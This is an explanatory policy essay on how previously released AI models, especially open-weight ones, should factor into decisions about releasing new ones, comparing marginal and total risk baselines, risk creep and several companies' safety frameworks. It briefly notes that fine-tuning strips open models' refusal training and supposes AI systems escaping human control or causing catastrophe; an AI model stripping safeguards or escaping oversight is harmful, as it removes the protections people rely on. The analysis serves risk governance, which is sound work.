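# How earlier AI releases should count in decisions about later models

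## What is being decided, and what a release can be compared with

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the governments that oversee them, often have to decide whether a new model should be released when a similar one is already public. Call the public model A and the new one B. Both might help someone break into a computer network or produce a dangerous pathogen, and B might do so a little better, or for less money. Withholding B will not remove A. People disagree about whether this means that releasing B would change very little or that it would add to an existing risk.

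Much depends on whether a release lets outsiders download the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine what it produces in response to a request. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers use of the model through its own service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. (Many people call such models "open source", but most of their developers keep back the training code and data.) The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, lists seven degrees of access, from models that no outsider can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to the publication of weights, code and data without restrictions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the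 powers that the developer of a closed model keeps: to update safety filters, watch for patterns of abuse, cut off access or shut the whole system down. The developer of an open-weight model has none of these powers.

### Why an open release is permanent

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can still use a copy stored or posted elsewhere. For the same reason, the developer of an open model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch to it, while the operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once.

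*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Publishing too soon is therefore harder to correct than waiting needlessly. Once the model is public, the developer can do little except help others defend themselves.

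Safeguards make little difference to this. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Filters and monitoring that a provider runs on its own servers are not included with the weights. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) covers guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA describe these controls as "no longer universally enforceable". The two companies also caution that a system's risk depends on the model, its use and the controls around it, not on openness alone. But a comparison between two open models should consider what people can get out of each after removing its safeguards.

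If A is closed, its existence is a weaker reason to publish B's weights than if A were open, because A's developer could still withdraw it or tighten its controls. (Thieves could make a closed model public, but as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights.) B's developer also usually has more options than releasing or withholding the model. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing its potential for harmful as well as useful work. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then a wider group gained access, and the company published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

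### What "available" leaves out

Anyone who argues from A's availability has to say who can use it. The cost of running a model is the obvious limit. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device. Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and retraining such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But people without the hardware can still rent access. Any company with servers can host a public model and sell access to it, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out in arguing for more American open releases. Renting does put a company between the user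 and the weights again, which someone planning a crime may prefer to avoid.

Users also differ in skill, but skilled users can share what they make. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources comparable to those of a model developer. An ordinary user need not know how to remove a model's safeguards if a professional team has already done it and posted the altered version for download. A may therefore become easier to misuse after its release, even if its developer does nothing.

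A person with bad intentions may not know that A could help, and may keep using a better-known but less capable model, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Moving from a closed service to an open model can also take effort. If B is famous and easy to use, it could reach people A never reached, even if the two do equally well in every test.

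### Three questions about two models

L(S) is the expected harm in a year when the set S of models is public, meaning the average of the possible amounts of harm, weighted by their probabilities. L(none) is the expected harm without modern AI models, which is above zero because people commit cyberattacks and could build weapons without such models. L(A) is the expected harm with A public, and L(A and B) is the expected harm with both public.

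One can ask three different questions. The first is what A's release changed, and the answer is the difference between L(A) and the harm in a world where A had never come out. The second is how much risk there is now, which is L(A). The third is what releasing B would change, which in the simplest case is L(A and B) minus L(A).

People easily confuse these with one another. If a year has passed since A's release without a disaster, that is some evidence about what A changed, but it is rather weak evidence if the harm in question is rare and enormous, and it is little evidence about B if B can do things that A cannot. If A has made the world much more dangerous, that is a reason to regret A and to spend more on defence, but it does not by itself show that withholding B would help. And even if B would add almost nothing to the present level of risk, that level may still be unacceptable.

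The forward-looking question is also difficult because the world will change even if the developer holds B back. Another developer may publish something similar. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If B is a closed frontier model and its developer is thinking of opening it, that figure gives a rough idea of how long an open equivalent might otherwise take to appear. The right comparison is therefore with the counterfactual, meaning what would happen if the developer held B back, and not simply with the world today.

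The effect on the answer can be large. Suppose B would add one unit of harm a year, and a rival will publish an equally capable model six months later whether or not B is released. If the two models together do no more harm than either alone, releasing B adds half a unit in total, because the rival's model would have caused the same harm after six months.

This reasoning is valid, but it rests on a forecast about rivals, and the person making the forecast usually wants to release. B's release might also lead the rival to release sooner. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the worry that if companies count the risk from their competitors' expected systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. It seems fair to ask a developer who relies on "someone else will do it" to say who, when, and in what form, since a rival's closed service is not equivalent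 to published weights.

### Baselines, marginal risk and total risk

A new model's marginal risk is the difference in risk between the world with that model and a baseline, which is the state of the world chosen for comparison. The term has no definite meaning until someone names the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Unlike the pre-AI baseline, it changes as new models are released, so once B is out, developers judge the next model against a world that includes B.

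*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how an analyst might estimate something like L(none). The analyst breaks a harmful scenario into steps and estimates how each would go without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement. The risk that language models add to this baseline is the marginal risk. The method fits crimes that people already commit better than it fits an AI system escaping human control, because there is no earlier rate of such escapes to start from.

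Williams and colleagues list other baselines in use: human performance on the same task, a company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats the lack of a shared baseline as a problem in its own right. Without one, two companies could each report that a new model adds little risk when one means compared with a search engine and the other means compared with the most dangerous model on the market. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends expressing increases in risk as absolute amounts rather than percentages, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

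Total risk is the risk from all available models together, whoever released them. It is harder to estimate than a difference in risk because, as Williams and colleagues note, catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. But people are exposed to the total risk, and a small example shows that neither of the usual comparisons limits it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L(none) = 10, L(A) = 14, L(B) = 14 and L(A and B) = 15, in some unit of yearly harm, and that society will tolerate a rise of 4.5. Each model alone adds 4. Together they add 5 rather than 8, because A already helps most of the people B could help.

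| Test for B | Calculation | Rise | Within 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-AI baseline: what B adds to the present world | L(A and B) − L(A) = 15 − 14 | 1 | Yes |
| Pre-AI baseline: what B would add if it were the only model | L(B) − L(none) = 14 − 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Limit on total risk: what A and B add together | L(A and B) − L(none) = 15 − 10 | 5 | No |

B passes the test against the present world and, when judged alone, against the pre-AI world. A also passed when it came out, adding 4. Both developers followed the rules, but together their releases exceed the limit by half a unit.

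"Compare with the pre-AI world" and "limit total risk" are therefore different rules, although people often speak as if one implied the other. The pre-AI world can be compared with B alone or with everything that is public once B is released, and only the second comparison limits the total. The post-AI test also lets the total grow, through a series of small additions. If ten more models followed A and each added 1 to the yearly harm in the world it entered, every one would pass, and yearly harm would have risen from 10 to 24. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, calls this gradual growth "risk creep".

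A limit on total harm also has problems. In the example, it stops B only because B came second, and stopping B prevents 1 unit of harm while the 4 from A remain. How to divide responsibility for that harm is a separate question. If a rival is about to release an equivalent model anyway, the total will exceed the limit whatever B's developer does, so the limit can work only if it also applies to the rival.

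Some people would count only what B adds to what is already possible, as Meta did when it built its 2025 framework around outcomes that a model would "uniquely enable". Others want a fixed baseline or a limit on the total, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against the last a "slippery slope". OpenAI and other companies have written rules that let them relax their own safeguards after a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. Others would judge a release by how much time it leaves defenders to prepare. Thinking Machines Lab raises a similar concern in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), where it asks both whether a model is safe and whether the world around it is ready.

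## The case for counting only what a new model adds to those already public

Supporters of a post-AI baseline point out that a decision can change only what happens after it. In the example above, withholding B would prevent only 1 unit of harm a year, so they would weigh that 1 unit against B's benefits.

People sometimes reason this way in other fields. Williams and colleagues note that where several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk from one more may seem fairly low, although such laboratories face much stricter oversight than AI companies do. They also mention a European transport principle that forbids new systems from being more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That comparison fits AI less well, because a new train usually replaces an old one, while B would be available alongside A.

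### What people lose when a developer withholds a model

Restricting models means losing benefits that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) describe in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others can build. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company. Researchers can study how the model works and repeat old experiments with it, which they cannot do once a company has retired a closed model. Small developers can adapt a model they could not afford to train. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of training Llama 2, a series of open models from Meta, at about $6 million in early 2024 prices.

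Microsoft makes a similar economic case, arguing that startups and universities can build on open weights without paying for a frontier model for every task. Tse and colleagues point out that security teams can also adapt open models and run them on their own systems, which lets them respond to attacks faster and depend less on a few suppliers.

If A can already do the harmful tasks, withholding B denies law-abiding people its benefits, and someone planning an attack can still download A. Releasing B could even reduce harm if it helps defenders more than attackers or its better safeguards draw casual users away from A.

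But the benefits of releasing B should also be measured by what it adds to A. If B can do nothing that A cannot, people lose little when B's developer withholds it, because they can use A instead. The case for release is strongest when B is much better than A at ordinary work and no better at anything harmful. That combination is hard to achieve in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw is the first step both to fixing it and to exploiting it.

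The comparison is also more practical, because testers can give A and B the same tasks and compare the results, whereas nobody can run a similar test for the total harm in the world. OpenAI compared its gpt-oss open-weight models with other companies' models in this way before it published gpt-oss in 2025.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues wrote while governments were considering whether to restrict open weights. Most of the 25 authors came from universities and non-profit groups, though a few worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The group thought the two sides of the debate often disagreed because each had examined a different part of the problem. So they set out six steps for a complete assessment, adapted from how computer security specialists analyse threats.

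One of the risks that they worked through was digitally altered sexual imagery of real people, made without their consent.

1. The assessor identifies the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources. Here the offenders are typically individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who alter pictures of public figures or people they know.
2. The assessor establishes how much risk would exist without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop. By 2020, users of one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older machine-learning techniques.
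3. The assessor describes the existing defences, again without open models. The software ran on ordinary devices and had already spread widely, so there was little hope of stopping people from making the images. But platforms could remove them, and a non-profit group called Stop NCII coordinated removals across several sites.
4. The assessor looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. In this case there was plenty. Users could fine-tune an open model, meaning train it further on chosen examples, until it produced sexual images of a particular person. Once someone had shared the altered model, people without expertise could use it far more easily than Photoshop. They could also get around an open model's safeguards easily, and several incidents had already harmed real people.
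5. The assessor considers how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Some image models run on a phone, so preventing their spread was not feasible. Platforms and governments could still act against models that people had adapted for this purpose, and against the images themselves, but anonymous and encrypted channels would limit what they could achieve.
6. The assessor states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The main one here was that even very good safeguards on future models would not stop people from misusing the models already released.

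Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk in this area, but not in searching software for security flaws. Attackers already had tools for finding such flaws, and the team knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to do so. Defenders could also use the same models to find and repair flaws first. But this conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers. It was also based on the models of early 2024, so it is of little use for judging the more capable models of 2026.

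The team also checked seven earlier studies, on subjects from email scams to biological weapons, against the six steps. Six were incomplete, and four contained no evidence of marginal risk. One biosecurity study, for instance, showed that an open language model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. But much of that information was already on the internet, so the finding did not by itself show that the model had made an attack more likely.

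Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. But it is not evidence of low risk either. When nobody has measured the marginal risk, the decision depends on who has to prove what. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) puts more of the burden of proof on developers who plan an open release, because they cannot reverse it. These developers should assess the model more thoroughly than they otherwise would, and should examine how easily people could remove its safeguards and share the "uncensored" result.

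### What changes when the baseline includes earlier open models

This work mainly compares open models with a world that has none, which its second and third steps describe. Developers sometimes cite it to support comparing a new open model with the last one. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) similarly summarises a related policy brief as comparing open models with closed models and older technologies. Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines, but neither of their worked examples compares one open model with another.

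The choice of baseline matters a great deal for sexual imagery. Open models as a group made the problem much worse than it was with only Photoshop and closed image generators. But if several good open models already run on a phone, one more of similar quality may add very little. The first comparison is useful to a government that wants to know how much harm open image models do, and the second to a developer deciding whether to publish another.

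The post-AI baseline can therefore be most permissive where earlier releases have done the most damage. It also permits risk creep over many releases. Even a similar model could add some harm if platforms have learned to detect A's images but not B's, so the assessor has to repeat the steps on defences for B.

### How companies have written the idea into their rules

Meta once had the clearest version of this approach. Under the framework it adopted in February 2025, a model reached the "critical" level if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a chain of events that could lead to a catastrophe (Meta, 2025). "Uniquely enable" meant that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta would stop developing such a model if it could not reduce the risk.

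This wording has a problem when either of two models would be enough for the scenario to occur. Suppose that either A or B could guide a novice through making a known chemical weapon. The scenario would still occur without one of them, because the novice could use the other. Neither model is essential, so neither meets the definition, even though the novice can now make the weapon.

The order of release also matters. If A was the only such model when its developer assessed it, A was essential, and a developer with Meta's rule should have stopped. But if A's developer had no such rule, or tested the model badly, no later model of equal ability would reach the critical level. The definition works better for models that are dangerous only in combination. If A can do half of a task and B the other half, the scenario would not occur without B, so B meets the definition even though it could not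 do the whole task alone.

Under its 2025 framework, Meta would not release models at the "high" level, meaning those that gave significant uplift toward a threat scenario without fully enabling it. But the framework defined an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources, including existing AI models. If those people have an earlier model, a study of a later one may find no uplift.

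In April 2026 the company replaced these rules with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which differs in several ways.

| | 2025 framework | April 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | The model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
| Meaning of the test | The model is "an essential controlling factor" | The model is "a material factor" |
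| Outcomes that count as new | Those that people cannot bring about with existing tools and resources | Those that people cannot bring about with existing tools and resources if they have no general-purpose AI |
| Response to high risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Response to critical risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |

Two models can both be material factors in the same kind of attack, so the new test largely avoids the problem of the two chemical weapons advisers. The change to "new" outcomes is just as important, because the comparison is now with people who have no general-purpose AI, which is much closer to a pre-AI baseline. A catastrophe that A has already made possible therefore still counts. Meta also now assesses any model likely to be at least as advanced as one it has already found could, without safeguards, contribute substantially to a catastrophe.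 A near copy of a dangerous model therefore still needs an assessment.

Some of the earlier approach remains. Part of the critical threshold still uses the phrase "uniquely enable", and the definition of an uplift study still gives the comparison group access to existing AI models. If testers apply that definition literally, B may again appear to add nothing.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the change, calls the new framework "more rigorous". The test does seem more rigorous, but the responses less obviously so, since Meta may now proceed at either level if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. For open-weight models, those safeguards would have to withstand people who train the model further, and Meta says it will take such people into account.

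Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives this comparison a smaller role. Microsoft first tests whether a model has a dangerous capability, then considers wider factors, such as the uplift the model gives beyond current tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". Singling out open-weight models makes sense because nobody can withdraw them. But Microsoft does not say how much weight it gives the comparison, so outsiders cannot tell when another company's release would change a model's rating.

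Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from February 2025, is less clear about what it compares a new model with. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is "material uplift" beyond other public research or existing tools. Williams and colleagues observe that existing tools might include other models. If they do, the threshold rises each time someone publishes a stronger model. If Amazon means only tools like search engines, the threshold barely moves.

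### How governments have used the comparison

In 2023 a US executive order required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the report in July 2024. It advised against restricting open weights at that time and recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. Anyone who wants evidence of marginal risk before imposing a restriction would naturally reach that conclusion, but the result then depends on whether somebody collects the evidence in time.

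The department took a different approach in January 2025, when it issued an export rule covering the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule reportedly set its threshold partly by the most capable open models, so that companies would not need a licence to export a closed model weaker than one anyone could download. In May 2025 the department announced it would rescind the rule.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to allow a similar comparison. According to Williams and colleagues, a company may be able to consider open models when deciding how well to protect its own model from theft, but it is less clear whether the company may do so when deciding on measures against misuse.

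The post-AI baseline is most convincing in cases of export and theft. Someone who steals a closed model gains little if a better one is free. The baseline is less convincing when the developer publishes that model, because it could reach people who do not use the better one.

### Measuring a new open model against the closed frontier

Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how closely developers should examine an open model before release. They compare the model with the most capable closed models (the closed frontier). A model that exceeds this frontier should receive the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that matches it should go through standard evaluations. For one well below it, they recommend a simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and the open-model community.

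Comparing a new model with the best closed models spares the developers of weaker models a great deal of work, and the closed models give a rough idea of what other developers may publish within months. But a closed model is a poor substitute for open weights if its provider monitors users and can ban them. For someone the provider would refuse, the relevant alternative is the best model available for download.

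Suppose the best closed model scores 100 on a scale of dangerous capability, the best open model scores 60, and a new open model, B, scores 80. B is 20 points below the best closed model, which might qualify it for a simplified evaluation. Yet releasing B would raise the capability available to people who rely on open models from 60 to 80. If a company then launches a closed model that scores 120, B falls further behind and seems to need less scrutiny, although neither B nor the people who might misuse it have changed.

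Other parts of the same framework point towards more caution. Tse and colleagues say that danger thresholds should be set at a lower level of capability for open models than for closed ones, because more people can modify an open model and its developer has less control. They want developers to test what a skilled team could make a model do with further training, and to suspend the release of any model that crosses certain "red lines". They also recommend periodic reviews of whether a series of releases has raised the total risk.

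These rules would limit the damage from a badly chosen comparison only if the developer discovers how dangerous the model is, and a simplified evaluation is the kind most likely to miss that. When a release can't be reversed, it would be safer to compare B with the most capable open model after removing the safeguards from both, and to require a full evaluation above some fixed level of dangerous capability, whatever other companies have released.

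## The case for a fixed baseline or a limit on total risk

One advantage of judging a model against a fixed level of dangerous capability, rather than against other models, is that nobody else's release can change the standard. Supporters of a pre-AI baseline, or of a limit on total risk, want the whole decision to work this way. In their view, a model that would have been too dangerous to release in 2023 does not become acceptable because other companies have since released dangerous models.

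### How small steps get past a limit

Risk creep allows a developer to reach in stages a level of risk that it could not reach in a single release. For example, a rule might forbid any release that adds more than 2 units of yearly harm to the world as it is at the time of release. The developer could not release a model that added 10 units, but it could release ten models in turn that each added 1. This can happen even if the developer isn't trying to evade the rule, because companies often improve their models in small steps.

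If the limit on each increase is a percentage, the increases also compound. If each release raises total risk by 2%, twelve releases raise it by about 27% (1.02¹² ≈ 1.268). At one release a month, the total would double in about three years. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that risk could easily grow exponentially if developers use existing models as the baseline.

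Small steps are also hard to detect. Suppose testers measure how often novices complete a dangerous laboratory task, and their studies cannot reliably detect a difference of less than 3 percentage points. Ten models in a row could each raise the success rate by 1 point, and a typical study comparing each model with the one before would find no clear difference. A study comparing the tenth model with no AI could detect the total increase of 10 points. So a fixed baseline can reveal gradual change that a moving one misses, even when the testers are honest and careful.

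A limit per release therefore needs to be combined with a limit on how much risk can be added each year. If each developer may add at most 2 units a year, it would need at least five years to add 10 units, however many releases it made. But ten developers could still add 20 units a year in total. A yearly limit of 2 units for the whole industry would prevent that, although someone would have to decide how to divide it among developers. Even then, the total could rise by 20 units in ten years, and it could keep rising unless there were also a ceiling on the total.

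Regulators in other industries often set risk limits per unit of activity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites limits per flight-hour in aviation and per reactor-year in nuclear power. These limits let total risk grow as people fly more or build more reactors, but regulators can count flights and reactors. AI has no obvious equivalent unit, since one open-weight release may lead to a handful of uses or to millions.

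The same paper describes a change in the American rules for rocket launches. Regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast pressure. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same in total. The separate limits had kept the total under control only because everyone knew how many there were, whereas nobody knows how many AI models developers will release.

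### What Alaga and Chen recommend

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, examines this problem in AI companies' published safety policies. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently say which of the two baselines they used, and worry that a shift towards the post-AI baseline would let risk creep go unchecked.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) shows that the Forum's members used very different baselines. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. Meta's 2025 rules included other frontier models in the baseline. A model that gave novices the same dangerous help as a public rival could therefore count as a serious risk at Anthropic but add no new risk under Meta's rules. But Anthropic's baseline was fixed only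 for this assessment, and its policy allowed it to consider what rivals were doing when it chose safeguards.

Alaga and Chen make three recommendations:

1. Developers should say which baseline they are using. This would cost them very little, and they could easily report both. Readers could then see both how little a new model changes and how much risk has already built up.
2. Developers should be more open about the factors that affect risk. These presumably include what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Outsiders can't estimate the total risk from several companies' models if each company publishes only its own conclusion.
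3. Developers should prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. They would need to start early, since open-weight releases are permanent.

None of this forbids a post-AI baseline. A company could follow the first two recommendations and still release a long series of models that each add a little risk, so limiting the total depends mostly on the third. For the third to work, somebody has to decide what level of risk is unacceptable and notice when the world is getting close to it. Williams and colleagues similarly compare gradual increases in risk to slowly heating water around a frog. They think the increases are especially likely to go unnoticed if no regulator or other body is watching the total.

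### A stricter rule for open weights

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, takes a firmer position. It accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful, but rejects this as the only comparison. Nobody can withdraw open models, so a baseline made up of them can hardly ever fall. The paper therefore says that the decision to publish a model's weights must not depend on how much riskier the model is than the previous open release.

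The paper instead proposes setting limits well below the point where harm becomes intolerable. For example, if the concern is that a model could match a human expert in knowledge useful for building weapons, the limit might be halfway to expert level. The paper also says that some limits should disregard safeguards because they are so unreliable.

Uncertainty in the test results matters too. Suppose the limit is an improvement of 5 percentage points in novices' success rate, and a study finds an improvement of 3 points with a plausible range from 0 to 7. The estimate is within the limit, but the top of the range is above it. In such a case, the paper recommends a larger study to find out whether the true effect is below the limit.

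These margins will sometimes block a model that would have done no serious harm. The paper accepts this because there is so little data on the risks. That argument seems reasonable for weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. It is less convincing for smaller harms that are easier to observe, because people can learn from them without risking a catastrophe.

### When developers expect the worst of each other

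*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* is more favorable to marginal risk, and generally recommends it over total risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. But the paper notes that the baseline might include a company's own earlier models, in which case one risky release can help justify the next. The baseline might also include models that competitors have not yet released, which is why the paper warns of mutual recklessness.

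The earlier figures show how this could happen. Yearly harm is 10 units without either model, 14 with A or B alone, and 15 with both. Suppose the two developers decide at the same time, under a rule that forbids a release that adds more than 2 units. If A's developer expects B to come out, it calculates that A will add only 1 unit, so it releases A. B's developer expects A to come out and releases B for the same reason. Harm rises by 5 units, although each developer believed it was adding only 1.

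If each developer had expected the other to hold back, each would have calculated an addition of 4 units and neither would have released. Either set of expectations would have proved correct. The outcome therefore depends on what the developers expect of each other, and a rumour that one is about to release could change it. With a pre-AI baseline, each would calculate 4 units whatever it expected of the other, and neither could release.

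A fixed rule also makes it harder for a company to justify a risk after the fact. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that companies should decide what level of risk is acceptable before they estimate a particular model's risk, since they have strong incentives to call the estimated level acceptable. A moving baseline weakens this protection, because other releases can raise the total risk a threshold permits even if the company never changes the threshold. The paper cautions that a firm threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, so regulators may need to check the figures.

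### When any of several developers could cause the same catastrophe

Critics of marginal risk sometimes argue that using it to judge frontier developers cannot make much difference. There are only about three to ten such developers, depending on how one counts, so each might seem to account for between a third and a tenth of the total risk. If the total is an intolerable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably intolerable too.

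This argument works when the risk from each developer is small. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and adding a second such model could double the probability of an escape. The argument fails when the risk from each developer is large, because the catastrophe may then be overdetermined, meaning it would happen even without one of its causes.

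Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system built determines the outcome. There is a 90% chance that it kills everyone and a 10% chance that it is aligned, meaning that it does what people want. If it is aligned, it also prevents dangerous systems from appearing later.

The chance that all three fail to build such a system is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. So there is a 99.2% chance that at least one succeeds, and the chance of catastrophe is 90% of that, or 89.28%. The same calculation gives the following results for other numbers of developers.

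| Developers | Chance that at least one builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, which is about a thirtieth of the total, not a third. Critics of marginal risk have to concede this. Dividing the total by the number of developers is roughly right for small, independent risks, but it can greatly exaggerate how much one developer adds to a large risk.

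The concession does little to help the case for a post-AI baseline. If any one of the three developers dropped out, the risk would fall by 2.88 percentage points, which adds up to only 8.64 points across the three. If all three dropped out together, it would fall by 89.28 points. Most of the risk is therefore missing from every developer's marginal calculation, even though the developers could remove all of it by acting together. With ten such developers, the chance of catastrophe would be almost exactly 90%, and each could truthfully say that it was adding less than one in a million.

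This simple example treats developers' chances of failure as independent, which they are not, because real developers use similar methods. If nobody yet knows whether a shared method is safe, an extra developer using it may add even less risk than the table shows. But an extra developer may also make the others hurry. If a third developer's arrival cut the chance of an aligned system from 10% to 5%, the risk of catastrophe would be 94.24%, and the newcomer would have added 7.84 percentage points instead of 2.88.

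Developers in this example also probably wouldn't want to go ahead alone, since that would mean a 72% chance of killing everyone, including themselves. Each might gladly stop if it were sure that the others would, but they have no way to agree to stop and check that everyone has kept to the agreement. Separate assessments of marginal risk can't provide that, and may make an agreement seem less urgent than it is.

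### Objections to a fixed standard

The Frontier Model Forum thinks a standard set at one date and never adjusted could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The careful developer may spend more on safety, release later and lose customers, while dangerous capabilities spread anyway. Total risk could rise if those customers move to a less safe model. The Forum doubts companies could keep to such a standard without industry-wide or international rules.

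The problem is real, even though the Forum represents the companies that a fixed standard would restrict. But it is a reason for common rules as much as for a moving baseline, because if every developer had to meet the same standard, none would lose business to a rival with a weaker one.

The Forum also suggests a compromise in which developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as those that currently prevail and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. How well it would work depends on what "currently prevail" means. If developers have to match the average, no developer can reduce its costs by falling far behind. If they only have to match the weakest, a single careless company could lower the standard for everyone. Even if safeguards stayed equally strict, total risk could rise as models became more capable.

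Another objection is that the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If a war leads to more cyberattacks, someone comparing risk with 2023 might wrongly blame new models for the increase. If hospitals and power companies improve their security, a limit set in 2023 may be stricter than it needs to be.

The way to avoid this is to keep AI out of the baseline but update everything else. An analyst using the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* could estimate each year what the risk would be without language models, given current defences and threats. This still counts as a pre-AI baseline because earlier AI releases never become part of it. But the estimate will become harder to make as AI spreads. Crime figures from before 2023 will become less relevant, and people in a study's comparison group may struggle to avoid AI even when they use an ordinary search engine.

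The most serious objection is that a fixed standard can forbid a release that would change almost nothing. Suppose B is nearly identical to A, so releasing it would raise yearly harm from 14 to 14.01 units. B on its own would still add about 4 units compared with the pre-AI world, so a rule with a limit of 2 would forbid it. The public would lose whatever B does better than A, but avoid only a hundredth of a unit of harm.

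Supporters can reply that developers often can't show that the addition is so small, and that their estimates tend to favour release. That justifies asking for good evidence, but not refusing a release when the evidence is good. It might be better to allow small additions and count each of them towards a shared limit. B could then be released, and a hundred models like it would use up 1 unit of whatever rise in risk society had decided to tolerate.

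Somebody would still have to choose that limit, and other industries offer little guidance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people varies between industries and countries from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Estimates of AI risk are also too unreliable for a strict numerical rule. The paper therefore recommends using risk limits mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger extra safety measures, because testers can measure capabilities more reliably than risk.

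### If the total is already too high

A limit on total risk is hardest to apply once other developers have exceeded it. Suppose society will tolerate a rise in risk of 4.5 units, model A has added 4, and a careless company has then released a model that adds 2 more. A third developer has a model, C, that would add 0.1, but the total is already 6 and will be over the limit whether or not C is released.

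Under a strict reading, C's developer should not release C, because nobody should add to a total that is already unacceptable. Withholding C would keep the total from rising, but it would still leave the world 1.5 units over the limit and would restrict careful developers because of someone else's carelessness. If the limit instead stopped applying once someone broke it, one reckless company could free everyone else from the rule.

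*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains that many other industries use two limits on risk. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The developer of C faces a somewhat different difficulty from these operators, because it cannot shut down A the way a nuclear operator can shut down a reactor that exceeds the upper limit.

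So a limit on total risk makes more sense as a rule for governments, or for the industry acting together, than for one developer. A government can require companies to withdraw closed models or strengthen their safeguards, and can pay for better defences against the open models that nobody can withdraw. Alaga and Chen's third recommendation is consistent with this, since any reduction in total risk has to come from somewhere other than C.

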